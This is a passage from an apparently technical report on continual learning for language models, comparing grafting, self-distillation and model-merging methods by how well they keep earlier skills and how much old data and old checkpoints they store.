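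Wu and colleagues also compared grafting with on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs with guidance from a copy that can see the correct solution. Grafting did better on both new and old tasks, and each training step was about ten times faster because the model did not have to generate responses. This result qualifies the earlier evidence that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting, since training on outside data can also work well if the developer controls how the resulting change is added to the model.

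In the maths experiments, the "old" tasks were other maths competitions, so higher scores on them show that the new skill transferred but don't show whether the model retained unrelated behaviour. None of the experiments tested earlier preferences or refusals of harmful requests, so grafting's value for preference training is still unknown.

### Do these combinations avoid storing old data?

Merging's main practical attraction is that it can work without old examples, but most of the combinations above give that up.

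| Method | Old examples used | Old weights or updates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with Hickok's consolidation | Stored images and earlier models' outputs | Model from before the current task |
| Repeated merging with replay | 500 stored examples | Model from before the current task |
| AIMMerging | 2% of each earlier dataset | Model from the previous merge |
| LifeAlign | A fixed-size buffer that takes in 20% of each new dataset | Every earlier stage's refined LoRA update |
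| Grafting with a mask | 1,858 solutions written by the current model | A donor checkpoint |

Grafting comes closest to avoiding old data. Wu and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from the current model's own solutions to maths problems, so they did not need the original training set. But they still had to choose prompts that represented the ability they wanted to keep.

In their test with invented facts, the training data also included 1,533 maths solutions, which they call replay samples in an appendix. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation used the same mixture, so the maths data does not explain why grafting did better. However, the near-perfect retention came from a run that included maths training, and maths was the ability used to measure retention.

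*Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) found that existing merging methods performed significantly worse when they could not store earlier knowledge, and proposed a method that keeps neither past models nor replay data. Published merging results may therefore not apply when a developer must delete old checkpoints along with old preference pairs.

For preference training, a developer could build grafting's retention set much as in synthetic replay, by writing new prompts about each old norm and having the current model respond to them. But the mask would protect only the behaviour those prompts bring out.
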